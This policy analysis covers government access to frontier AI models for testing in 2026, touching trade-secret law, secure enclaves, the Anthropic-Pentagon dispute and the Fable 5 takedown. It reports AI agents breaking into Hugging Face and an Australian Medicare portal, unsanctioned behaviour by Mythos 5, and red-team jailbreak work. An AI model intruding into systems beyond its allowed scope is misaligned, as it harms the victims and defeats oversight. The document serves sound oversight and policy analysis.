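In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without paying, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use some of that data when it considered rivals' applications, and publish much of it.

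The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a trade secret is property to the extent that state law treats it as property. The right lasts only while the owner protects the secret, so a company loses it by revealing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

The Court then asked whether disclosure by the government would be a "taking", a seizure of property that the government has to pay for. The answer depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data, and the law had changed twice.

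| Date of submission | What the law gave Monsanto | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise about this kind of data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee of secrecy for data it had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and publish much of the data | No, if the agency kept to the statute |

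The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout the first period, but the Court did not think it was enough. The act punishes unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee secrecy, and it offers even less assurance against an agency's own use of the data. Justice O'Connor dissented on the data from that period, objecting that the majority had relied on "some evidence" that the agency's practice was well known (text reproduced by the O'Connor Institute).

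A lower court had barred the agency from applying the 1978 rules, but the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. A government promise of secrecy may therefore not prevent a disclosure, though it may entitle the company to compensation.

The protection a developer gets under a voluntary AI agreement therefore depends heavily on the agreement's wording at the time of submission. If the agreement contains an express and authorised promise of secrecy, and the developer marks its files as trade secrets, the developer is in roughly Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978. A cooperative research agreement is the closest match, because its guarantee is also in a statute. If the agreement has no secrecy term, the developer can probably still resist a public-records request, but it has a weak claim to compensation. If the agreement reserves the government's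 right to publish certain findings, the developer has little basis to object when officials publish them.

The effect of a nonbinding memorandum is less clear. The developer could argue that an express promise raised its expectations whether or not a court would enforce the document. The government would answer that it is unreasonable to rely on a promise after signing a statement that the promise isn't binding. No court is known to have decided this question for an AI testing agreement.

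Compensation would also be a poor substitute for lost weights. A court would have to value a model that might have been worth billions or might have been obsolete within months. If a hacker or a disobedient employee took the weights, the developer would probably have no takings claim, since such a claim requires authorised government action.

### The six protections in the June order

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to covered frontier models subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements, but the text in the Federal Register defines none of them. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq noted in June that the details, including safeguards for weights and trade secrets, would come during implementation. The August framework may now contain those details, but it remains unpublished.

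| Protection | What a developer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Which agencies and people may see the material |
| Cybersecurity | What standard the government's machines must meet, and who checks |
| Insider risk | How officials vet testers and record what they open |
| Intellectual property | Who owns the tools and discoveries that come out of a test |
| Use | Whether officials may use what they learn for anything except the assessment |
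| Nondisclosure | How long the duty lasts, and whether it follows testers into their next job |

The limits on use may be the most important, because the NSA conducts espionage as well as defending networks. If its testers watched a model find an unknown flaw in widely used software, they could report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. After *Monsanto*, a developer that objects to the NSA keeping the flaw cannot count on the Trade Secrets Act or sue under the order, so it would need a written limit in its own agreement.

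### European and British rules

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is more specific about confidentiality than anything the American government has published for its voluntary tests. Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article also preserves exceptions from EU trade secrets law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

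A member of the public can still ask the Commission for documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such balancing test.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two main exemptions. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest. Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained in confidence, if releasing it would let the supplier sue. It has no separate public-interest test, although a court considers the public interest in deciding whether such a lawsuit would succeed. Like Exemption 4, section 41 covers only information obtained from others, so the British institute would have to justify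 withholding its own test results mainly under section 43 or a national security exemption.

### A second copy is a second target

A developer with excellent legal protection could still have its weights stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 3% chance each year of breaking into any one site. If the company and an agency each hold a copy, and the risks are independent, the annual chance of theft rises to 5.9% (1 − 0.97²). A classified network may well be harder to enter than a company's, but unless it is perfectly secure, the extra copy adds some risk. A building with models from five developers would also attract more capable thieves than a building with models from one.

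The NSA has lost valuable secrets before. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and the following year other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Researchers who tested the internal defences of Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses there too. Keeping weights at the company leaves fewer places to defend, though it doesn't make them safe.

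Knowledge in people's heads is harder to protect than files, because the few specialists who can test frontier models move between government, research groups and the developers. Collin Burns, briefly CAISI's director, had worked at two of the companies it tests. Federal ethics law limits how former officials may lobby their old agencies, but it doesn't generally stop a tester from joining a rival of a company she examined. Most non-compete clauses are also unenforceable in California, where several developers are based. Nondisclosure agreements help, but it is difficult to prove that an idea came from a document someone read two years earlier.

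Developers can reduce this risk by showing each tester only what the task requires. Someone measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't need to know its training recipe. Anthropic took this approach when it gave METR's staff broad access to its systems but kept the architecture off limits.

### Where the test runs

If the test runs on the developer's machines, the weights stay there, but the developer may see the questions. It could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would then mean little. A contract or a promise not to log the questions reduces this risk, but testers have to trust the developer to keep it. Testers cannot send classified questions to an ordinary company server.

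Testing a model on government machines keeps the test questions secret but exposes the model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme of this type, in which volunteers submit models to a closed environment and never see the test data. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that the programme began with image analysis, including in quantum science. Such work involves far less sensitive secrets than those of a frontier developer.

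The government may also lack the hardware to run models itself. In March NIST looked for private contractors to run open-weight models for CAISI, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Using contractors creates no theft risk for weights that anyone can download, but a contractor's data centre would be one more place from which a closed model could be stolen.

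A third method is meant to hide each side's secrets from the other. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement on such methods with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on other people's private data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when models, data or test questions must stay confidential. The announcement does not mention any test of a frontier model.

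The method usually relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. A test goes roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run inside the enclave.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the tester sends in encrypted questions.
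4. The enclave runs the model and releases only the results that both sides approved in advance.

Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind evaluation in August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an auditing organisation, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried OpenMined's software in 2024, but only with public material, including GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

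The trial is progress because both sides put actual secrets into the enclave. But Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and answering a fixed set of questions is much simpler than spending days attacking a simulated network. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware and Google's implementation of it. Researchers have broken some enclaves by attaching equipment to a computer's memory, which is easiest for the building's owner.

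Enclaves also suit routine tests with fixed questions better than open-ended exploration. A tester exploring a model's activations needs to follow up unexpected findings, and the more the enclave lets her see, the less it protects the developer's secrets. She would also need proof that the enclave holds the weights of the model the company actually uses. For now, the developer's machines seem the best place for most tests, and a classified government site seems best for tests whose questions must stay secret. Enclaves could take over the routine tests fairly soon.

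### What secrecy keeps from the public

These protections can also keep the testers' findings from businesses and voters who may need them. Since *Argus Leader*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Three justices would still have required genuine harm. Without that requirement, an agency could withhold a company's own record of a safety failure even if publishing it would mainly embarrass the company.

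CAISI has published far more about a Chinese model that anyone can inspect than about the unreleased American models it has tested. It evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its findings, which NIST lists among its news. It stopped publishing assessments altogether after the June order.

Most results could be published without revealing a trade secret. When the British institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest hacking test, competitors learned that the model was good but not how OpenAI had built it. Criminals could use details of an unrepaired weakness, but testers can publish those after the repair.

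Congress made a similar distinction for pesticides in 1978. It opened health and safety data to the public but kept manufacturing processes secret unless disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. The Supreme Court found that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data under these rules.

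But Monsanto had to submit the data to sell its pesticides, whereas an AI developer can decline a voluntary agreement if it dislikes the terms. Officials who insist on publishing everything may therefore end up with less to publish. Britain's experience suggests that Washington could allow more openness than it currently does, because the institute publishes unflattering findings and OpenAI still gives it models before release.

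## Whether voluntary access has held under pressure

OpenAI tolerates the British institute's unflattering findings, but none is publicly known to have prevented a launch. Voluntary access is tested more severely when a finding could seriously harm a company, or when the government is already angry with the company. Several episodes in 2026 came close to these conditions, and they went wrong in different ways.

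### The incentive to cooperate

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a company lets testers in as long as the cost of access plus the expected loss from what they find is lower than the cost of refusing:

C + p × L < R

C is the burden of access in staff time, chips and delay. The testers have a probability p of finding something damaging, and L is the resulting harm to the company. R is the harm to the company from refusing access, including lost contracts, bad publicity and official hostility.

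| Situation | C | p | L | C + p × L | R | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | $5m | 2% | $500m | $15m | $60m | Cooperate |
| A crisis, with a government that can only complain | $20m | 40% | $2,000m | $820m | $200m | Refuse |
| A crisis, with a government that can stop sales | $20m | 40% | $2,000m | $820m | $1,500m | Cooperate |

A crisis makes cooperating riskier for a company because, after an accident, everyone has reason to expect testers to find a problem, and a finding could now lead to a cancelled launch or a lawsuit. It can also make refusing riskier, since officials are paying attention and may use powers they normally wouldn't. In the last row, the company cooperates unless the chance of a damaging finding exceeds 74% ((1,500 − 20) ÷ 2,000).

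A threat strong enough to prevent open refusal can still be much too weak to stop a company from hiding a model. Suppose the company in the last row shows testers everything except one troubling model, and officials have a 10% chance of finding out. The expected cost of refusing falls from $1.5 billion to $150 million. Full access would cost $820 million, so the company hides the model.

Real companies' decisions are less simple than this. Many employees want to find dangerous faults, and finding one can save the company money by preventing an accident. But the consequences a company would have faced for refusing access are still worth considering in each case below.

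### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-known dispute between a developer and the American government was about how the military could use a model, and only indirectly about testing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, officials worried that the company might try to restrict that use. The Pentagon then asked developers to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance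 or fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get its software anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The threats were inconsistent, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence while the label would have treated it as a danger. Anthropic had until 5:01 pm that Friday to comply. On Thursday, Amodei said there had been "virtually no progress", according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

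On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon had up to six months to move to other products. Hegseth is not publicly known to have carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Congress wrote the laws behind the label to protect military systems from enemy sabotage and infiltration. No American company had publicly received the label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars. Hegseth designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on 9 March.

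| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pentagon contracts related to military information systems | Pentagon work, with a possible extension to civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

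The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April ruling undid the March injunction. This appears to be a mistake, because the two courts considered different designations.

In August the California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington judges treated the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according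 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Washington ruling could affect other developers. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every frontier developer does both, so any that refuses a contract term the Pentagon considers essential could face the same label. However, the judges were deciding about military purchasing and did not consider a refusal to let officials test a model. The two rulings suggest that a developer may criticise the government's terms in public without official punishment, but that refusing those terms is riskier.

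The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the Pentagon in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point, since a commander can't plan operations around software that may refuse an order. But a buyer who finds a contract term unacceptable usually just buys from someone else. The label went further by barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

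The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for that prediction.

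### Testing continued during the dispute

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 5 May, nine weeks after Hegseth's formal determination, the Commerce Department's testing center described its memorandum with the company as ongoing and updated. Anthropic also worked with the American government and the British institute in the weeks before it released Fable 5, a new version of Claude, on 9 June. Together with private testers, they attacked the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From about late April, the company was in contact with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and unnamed national security agencies about the June executive order.

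Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to look cooperative while it was suing the government. But the Commerce Department's statement about the memorandum supports it, and the California judge noted in August that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

The government and Anthropic kept their testing arrangement going for months, even though the government was angry and the two were in court against each other. This counts in favour of voluntary access, but the arrangement was easier to keep than it looks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions, and the Commerce Department's testers were unlikely to find anything that would weaken Anthropic's position on that. Anthropic also had more reason than usual to want a good opinion from government testers, because the Pentagon had called it a security risk. In the terms of the illustration,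 refusing became worse for Anthropic, while the expected loss from testing stayed much the same.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because of a government order, after officials had asked for its removal and failed to get it. The main events, in Washington time, were:

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.
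- **11 June, evening.** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.
- **12 June, early.** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.
- **12 June, 1 pm.** Officials telephoned to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company.
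- **12 June, 5:21 pm.** Anthropic received a written export control directive from the Commerce Department.
- **12 June, about 10 pm.** Users lost access.

The account of the calls and the failed attempt at persuasion comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources on both sides. Axios reports that Anthropic kept the models running past the 90-minute deadline and switched them off only after the written order arrived.

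The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The result was the complete takedown that officials had demanded that afternoon.

The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

#### Was there an emergency?

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern as a reason, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The law firm Mayer Brown thought there was public evidence for this worry but no precedent for a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the firm also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department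 had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using remote software does not, and Congress was considering a bill to let it control such use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way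 out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the takedown would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The British institute's finding sounds more serious. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads its red team, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. His team got malicious answers to single questions in a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish whether this contributed to the American order, and Anthropic named only Amazon's report as the trigger.

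The agreements had therefore given officials a chance to examine the safeguards before launch, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic. Two days after the launch, a call from Amazon alarmed officials. Testing can miss things, so a late discovery is not surprising. The greater failure was that the two sides had not agreed how to judge a jailbreak's severity or how quickly the company had to respond. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use.

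Anthropic reported that researchers from the American testing center examined the old and new safeguards during the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed their superiors. Outsiders have only the company's account, because officials had told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments. It is also unclear whether anyone consulted the center before issuing the order.

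#### What the government gained and lost

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

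Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and set aside computing power for joint research. It had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

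The government therefore came out of the crisis with promises of deeper access than before. But Anthropic negotiated while its two newest models were largely off the market. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) noted that the exact terms remain undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls. The letter also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. An agreement made under these conditions can keep a company cooperative, but the company may be cooperating mainly because of the threat of renewed controls.

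The threat may also make the company less candid. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and it now knows that one report, even a disputed one, can lead to a product being taken off the market within a day. It can now expect greater harm from a finding, as well as from refusing. An employee who finds a weakness in a future model therefore has a stronger reason to consult lawyers first. Defenders of voluntary partnership fear that legal compulsion would have the same effect. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic has withheld anything for this reason, and it says government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

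The order probably interrupted testing as well. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and the directive barred foreign nationals, so the British institute presumably lost its access within days of reporting progress towards a universal jailbreak. No known published exemption covered it. If so, the American government shut out the testers who had reported the most worrying result, and the interruption lasted up to 18 days.

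### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know whose agents were responsible, so it could not have told the government.

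OpenAI investigated the incident itself and let in outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. The reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The outside investigators were independent, but they were private specialists and had only the access OpenAI gave them.

No government body is publicly known to have used an access agreement to investigate the attack. OpenAI had arrangements with the American center and the British institute, so both governments already had people who knew its models. But reconstructing the attack required logs, staff interviews and permission to inspect internal systems, and no published description of the American memorandum mentions any of these.

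Officials may have received this information privately. American security agencies seldom disclose whom they have contacted, and a broad clause on joint research might have covered some of the work. But neither side has said that an agreement gave officials a right to the records, and outsiders learned about the incident from companies and private researchers.

Routine testing continued after the break-in. OpenAI submitted Astra for American review and gave it to the British institute before the model's September release. OpenAI therefore did not withdraw from its existing arrangements, though withdrawing then would have looked very bad.

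The closest public example of government testers following up on an incident is the British institute's study of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, published after the break-ins by Anthropic's agents. The study was useful because it examined the behavioural tendency behind such incidents, but the institute is not known to have inspected Anthropic's records of the break-ins.

### The Australian Medicare case

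The longest known delay involved a government that was itself the victim. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion was discovered only in August. Australia was notified on 10 September, and its officials told the public on 23 September.

The notice came 84 days after the intrusion and 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on which day in August the discovery happened. At least 44 days passed between the intrusion and the discovery.

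A reporting rule would shorten only the part of that delay that came after someone knew there was something to report. Under a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery, like the one New York is introducing, Australia would have been notified by 3 September at the latest and possibly by early August.

Testing before a launch would not have shortened the earlier part either. A tester might have learned that an agent could break into such a portal, but not that it had done so in June. Someone would have had to notice the agent's activity in its logs or in the portal's records. Officials with continuing access to OpenAI's internal records could in principle have done this. But OpenAI's staff already had access to those records, so officials would have needed better monitoring or more people to notice the activity sooner.

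No access agreement is publicly known to have played a part in the Medicare case. Even if Australia had a testing arrangement like Britain's, officials would have found it difficult to use, because they would have had no reason to ask about an intrusion they didn't know about.

### Where compulsion followed

Some authorities have turned to compulsory powers. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency had an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in did not prompt it, at least not by itself.

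Companies have to answer the commission's orders whether or not they have signed an access agreement. Because the commission handles consumer protection and competition, its staff may ask whether a company's public safety claims were true, or whether rivals coordinated. They would have less reason to measure what a model can do, and might need the testing center's help to understand the companies' answers. The inquiry has not published any findings about the summer's incidents.

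California was more confrontational and sued in November. If a suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge can punish a company that refuses. Discovery can reach emails and internal reports that voluntary testers are unlikely to see, but it is slow, and the judge may keep much of the material confidential.

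These actions change the incentives for later cooperation. A developer that expects a regulator or court to obtain what it volunteers to a tester has a reason to volunteer less. But concealment also becomes riskier, because investigators may eventually obtain the records anyway. The FTC inquiry and the California suit are too recent to show which effect is stronger.

### Refusals, withdrawals and uncovered events

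The failures of 2026 had different causes, and an access agreement could do more about some of them than others.

| Episode | What the known arrangement covered | What government learned, and when | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute, from February | A contract for military use; a separate testing memorandum with Commerce | Anthropic's refusal of two uses, by late February | The company refused contract terms and the government stopped buying, but testing continued |
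| Fable 5, June | Tests of the safeguards before launch | Amazon's jailbreak, on 11 June | The company declined to pull the model and the government cut off access |
| Hugging Face, July | Tests of major models before and after release, and joint research | The attack by 16 July, when it became public; OpenAI's role no earlier than 20 July, as far as is known | No known arrangement covered an investigation |
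| Medicare portal, June to September | No relevant arrangement publicly known | The intrusion, on 10 September | Nobody noticed for weeks, and notice came later still |

No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused a government's request to test a model during a crisis. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and it declined to withdraw a product for several hours, but neither was a refusal to let officials examine anything. This supports voluntary access, but the evidence has a major gap because a company that hid a model would leave no public refusal. There has also been no public case that properly tests the incentive argument, in which officials ask for deep access to an unreleased model just after an accident and the company could lose its launch because of what they find.

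**Withdrawal by a government.** In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. His administration barred all foreigners from two models in June, and in September it asked developers to make the British institute wait for access. At least the last of these actions disrupted British access. The most visible interruptions that year came from the US government, although most discussion of access agreements is about whether companies will keep their promises. A law requiring developers to give testers access would not have prevented these interruptions unless it also limited what the executive could do.

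**Events outside the agreement.** After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with government testers, and neither government is known to have ended an agreement because of the incidents. The known arrangements gave officials models to test, but officials needed prompt notice of the break-ins and a record of what the agents had done. A company could have kept every promise in such an arrangement without telling its government about the attack, leaving officials to learn of it from the victim.

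## What a standby agreement would have to settle

A standby agreement would settle in advance who has to call whom after an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, how soon officials can arrive, and what they may see. No frontier developer has publicly signed one, but governments have long had similar arrangements with airlines, telecoms companies and vaccine makers, and have sometimes had to use them.

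### Airlines that sign up before a war

After the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, President Truman wanted a way to borrow commercial aircraft in an emergency. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet dates from December 1951 and is based on Title I of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). Airlines contract to pledge specific aircraft, with at least four full crews for each. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime transport business, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

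The military can call up the aircraft in three stages, which cover regional crises and disaster relief, a major war, and national mobilisation. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval. An airline then has 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready. The airline's staff fly and maintain the plane, while the military decides where it goes.

By 2021 the Pentagon had activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the Iraq war and the evacuation of Afghanistan. For the evacuation, six airlines supplied just 18 aircraft to carry evacuees onward from bases outside the country, so that military planes could concentrate on flights to and from Kabul.

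The terms probably held because airlines benefit from membership every year, including the many years without an activation. Air Mobility Command, which directs the missions, has also guaranteed at least 12 hours of use a day for each activated aircraft, so airlines are less likely to bear the cost of idle planes. And the military knows how well each airline operates, because its pilots and mechanics inspect the airline before it receives a contract and officials review its performance every six months.

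These incentives can weaken. In *Military Readiness*, a report from the early 2000s, Congress's auditors found that the fleet could respond as planned but warned that the promise of peacetime business might be losing its effect.

### Inspection rights attached to a telecoms licence

A foreign-owned company that wants to carry calls between the United States and other countries needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A group of security officials known as Team Telecom reviews such applications and often asks for a national security agreement before approval. According to *Companies Will Feel The Weight Of Team Telecom Oversight*, Team Telecom has no direct regulatory power. Its agreements are contracts, which the FCC makes conditions of the authorisation. The agreements commonly let officials visit premises, inspect records and interview staff.

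China Telecom's American subsidiary signed an agreement with the US government in 2007. In 2020 the group of agencies known as Team Telecom recommended that the FCC revoke the company's authorisation. Bloomberg Law reported that breach of the agreement was a key factor. The agencies complained that the company had been slow to answer their questions and had made inaccurate statements to them and to customers. The FCC revoked the authorisation the following year. Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China* notes that officials had found the company a difficult partner.

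The inspection terms mattered because the company needed its licence to keep carrying those calls. But revocation is a blunt penalty, and officials may tolerate many late answers before they shut down a network. In this case, growing distrust of China probably mattered as much as the breaches. AI developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, so a standby agreement would need another means of enforcement.

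### Vaccines promised before a pandemic

Under a framework that the 194 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2011, vaccine makers receive samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential and, in exchange, sign binding contracts to supply part of any pandemic vaccine they make. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, count 17 such contracts, which cover about 11% of expected world production, or at best 940 million doses in the first year. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos all work for the WHO, which runs the scheme.

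Each manufacturer promises a percentage of its output as it is produced, so one that has pledged 10% owes ten of every hundred doses from the start, and owes more if production grows. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody has called on these contracts. The main danger, according to Rawlings and colleagues, is that a government could ban exports and keep the promised doses at home. The American directive of June 2026 presumably cut British testers off from Anthropic's models in much the same way.

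The European Union had to invoke its contract with AstraZeneca. In the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), the company promised its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to build capacity for 300 million doses. The contract defines these as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need to end the pandemic. In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would fall short. Euronews (2021) reported that the company eventually cut its forecast for the end of June from 300 million doses to 100 million.

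The Commission began a dispute procedure in March, got no extra doses from it and went to court in Brussels. In June the judge ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June, and AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 40 million of the 50 million.

Both sides claimed victory. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) emphasised the judge's finding that AstraZeneca had deliberately reserved a British factory's output for Britain. In a statement carried by American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*, the company pointed out that the EU had no priority over other customers. The contract counted British factories among those the company should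 try to use, but the judge did not accept that this gave the EU priority, as the law firm Brabners explains. In the September settlement, AstraZeneca agreed to deliver 135 million doses by the end of the year and another 65 million later, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Deal ends legal row between EU and AstraZeneca* (2021).

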